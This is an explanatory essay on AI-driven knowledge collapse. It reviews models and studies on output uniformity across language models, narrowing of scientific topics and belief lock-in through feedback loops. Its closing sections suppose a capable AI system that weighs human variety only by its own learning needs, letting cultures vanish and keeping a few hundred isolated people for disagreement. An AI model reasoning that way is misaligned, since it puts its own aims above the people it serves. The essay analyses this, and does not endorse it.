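Andrew Peterson's model of knowledge collapse is about what happens when a shared source is cheap. *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) quotes his definition of the problem as a "progressive narrowing over time" of the information available to people. His model makes four main assumptions:

1. Knowledge has a common centre and rare, less familiar edges.
2. People can learn from the whole range, or more cheaply from an AI system that leaves out the edges.
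3. They choose whichever they expect to be worth more, judging from past experience.
4. What the public knows depends on what people have recently learned.

In Peterson's default case, making AI content 20% cheaper leaves public beliefs 2.3 times as far from the truth as they would be without the discount. The second assumption matters most. If an AI system instead helped people find obscure papers in languages they couldn't read, it would make the edges easier to reach, and a discount could broaden what people know.

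The outcome also depends on where people get the material they don't take from AI. Suppose rare diseases account for 20% of what doctors see, and doctors take half of what they write from an AI system that mentions rare diseases half as often as the texts it learned from. If the other half comes from their own patients, the share of their writing about rare diseases falls from 20% and settles at about 13%. If the other half comes from earlier articles, the share drops by a quarter with each round of writing, to about 1% after ten rounds. The biased AI system distorts the record in both cases, but knowledge of rare diseases disappears only if doctors stop adding new observations.

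*RAG Collapse* (2026) describes how the second case could arise. Many AI systems search for documents before they answer. In the paper's simulations, their answers become less varied when those documents contain their own earlier answers. People can create the same loop. A journalist might ask ChatGPT for the best films ever made and write an article about them in her own words. Software that detects AI-written text wouldn't flag her article, even though the list of films came from the model. According to the paper, journalists who rely on Google's top results do something similar, but AI makes such articles much cheaper to produce.

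### How similar are language models' answers?

The best-known evidence of uniform output comes from Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*. They tested more than 70 language models, 25 of them in detail, on 100 open-ended requests based on real users' questions, such as writing a metaphor about time. Each model answered each request 50 times. They then used software to turn each answer into a list of numbers, and compared the lists to score how similar the answers were, up to a maximum of 1.

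When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Different models also gave similar answers, with average similarities between pairs of models from 0.71 to 0.82. Two versions of Alibaba's Qwen model wrote exactly the same motto for a self-help page. Most of the metaphors for time compared it to a river.

These scores are hard to interpret without a baseline. Jiang and colleagues report that answers to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but two answers to the same request share a topic and much of their vocabulary. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) therefore compared answers to the same request that expressed different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and between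 20% and 32% of them scored above 0.8. Answering the same question therefore explains much of the similarity that Jiang and colleagues measured, but not all of it, since their pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often.

Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the answers are concentrated. The river appeared in 80.5% of the 750 time metaphors they collected from 15 newer models, and in 90.2% of those from 43 of the models in the original study. But people have compared time to a river since ancient Greece, and neither team measured how often people choose it today. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers but suspected that most of them came from language models.

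They also found that changing the instructions made the answers more varied by several measures. When they told the models to write as a poet known for startling images, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. But the share of answers they couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas showed no statistically significant increase. Simple instructions can therefore make answers less concentrated on one idea, but it isn't clear that they produce many new ideas.

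This uniformity is a by-product. A model gains nothing when other models also choose the river metaphor, so the results are no evidence that AI systems seek a simpler world. They bear only on whether variety is being lost, and they test that imperfectly because a metaphor can't be wrong. To learn whether several models are as good as several independent advisers, researchers should ask the models questions with known answers and count how often they make the same mistake.

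People also won't necessarily become more alike when models give similar answers, since they may edit the answers or use them for different purposes. Doshi and Hauser studied people directly in an earlier experiment with short stories. The title of their 2024 paper, *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content*, summarises their findings.

### AI in science

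Science may show the same split between individual and collective effects. Hao and colleagues examined 41.3 million research papers for *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024). Scientists who used AI in their research published 3.02 times as many papers as those who didn't, received 4.84 times as many citations, and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier. But the range of topics narrowed, by about 4.6% in the version later published in *Nature*, as AI-assisted work moved towards areas with plenty of data. Scientists also did less follow-up work that engaged with one another's results.

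Scientists who adopt AI may already have had more money, better data or more ambition, so the individual gains don't measure AI's effect on a career. The narrowing might not be caused by AI either, if fields with a lot of data attract scientists whether or not they use AI. The study also covers several eras of AI, so much of what it describes predates chatbots.

*Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) reports that papers using AI tend to be more novel, both in what they study and in how they combine existing ideas. This is also a correlation, and its strength depends on how researchers use AI. Papers that adapt AI to the needs of a particular field are especially novel in what they study and are cited more often.

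The two results are compatible. Suppose ten laboratories work on ten different diseases, and eight of them move to designing new proteins because the data there are good. Their papers may all be highly original, but the ten laboratories now cover three subjects instead of ten. The measured novelty of each paper would rise while the measured breadth of the field fell. Whether this is a loss depends on what the abandoned subjects would have produced, which neither study can show.

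Qiu and colleagues are concerned with beliefs rather than topics. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025), they model people who learn from an AI system that also learns from them. If there are $N$ agents, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ measure how much people and the AI system trust each other, the critical point is

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 = 1$$

When the left side was 0.9, the group's beliefs moved towards the truth. At 1.1, the group settled on a false value in all 15 simulated runs. The danger is that people mistake their own opinions, returned to them through the AI system, for fresh evidence. With 101 agents, a trust of just over 0.1 in each direction is enough to cross the threshold, so a large group could settle on a false belief even if no one trusts the system very much.

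This threshold depends on agents not noticing that they are hearing their own opinions repeated back. Someone who knew where the system's answers came from could give them less weight. Qiu and colleagues also examined records of real ChatGPT use and found sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new versions came out. That fits their hypothesis, but the drops may also have occurred because new versions attracted different users or led people to use the system for different tasks.

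### Would AI systems lose from a more uniform society?

Language models learn from what people write, so they would have less to learn if people wrote less that was new. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (2026) connects this to Rogers' paradox, a puzzle about imitation. Suppose finding something out for oneself brings a benefit of 10 and takes effort worth 4, leaving 6. Copying takes no effort, so copiers do better at first. As copying spreads, fewer people check the facts, so more of the copies are out of date as the world changes. Copying stops spreading when copiers also average only 6, which leaves the group no better off than when nobody copied.

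The same paper describes 2026 simulations by Collins and colleagues in which people could also copy from an AI system that tracked the population's average. The paradox remained, but it disappeared when people could learn for themselves after finding that a copied answer had failed. An AI system that learns from a society therefore benefits if some people keep checking its answers.

How much an AI system benefits from independent human opinions depends on how accurate it already is. Suppose the system is right 95% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and independent people are right 70% of the time. If three people all disagree with the system, it is still more likely to be right. If four do, it is more likely to be wrong. A system that is right 99.9% of the time should change its answer only if at least nine people all disagree with it. Human disagreement becomes less useful as the system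 becomes more capable, but it still has some use if people haven't taken their opinions from the system.

Even a real loss may not restrain a system, because others would bear most of it. *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) reviews a model in which AI replaces people's efforts to learn, so they stop adding to the shared knowledge that both people and machines rely on. The paper finds the model's prediction of collapse doubtful, partly because nobody has measured how much less effort people would make, but accepts that the harm falls on everyone. Suppose ten companies each gain 3 from a product that makes writing more uniform, and each product does 10 worth of damage to the data that all ten share. Each company bears only 1 of the damage from its own product, so it goes ahead, and together they gain 30 and lose 100. A single dominant system would bear the whole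 loss and so have more reason to hold back, although it would also have more power over people. Like Scott's foresters, it might still accept a loss that comes late enough.

A capable system might also learn in other ways. AlphaGo's successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned Go without any human games by playing against itself, which was possible because the rules determine who has won. A system could do something similar in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof, or in chemistry if it had a laboratory. The review of the cognitive commons calls the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend. A system would still need people to tell it what they want or believe, but only if their answers could change what it did.

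A system that needed human variety would have reason to protect only the part it could learn from. It might protect independent laboratories but not local ways of cooking, praying or crossing the street. It could keep a record of anything that doesn't change and let the original disappear. If it needed new disagreement, a few hundred well-isolated people might be enough, and it would have no reason of its own to preserve variety among everyone else.
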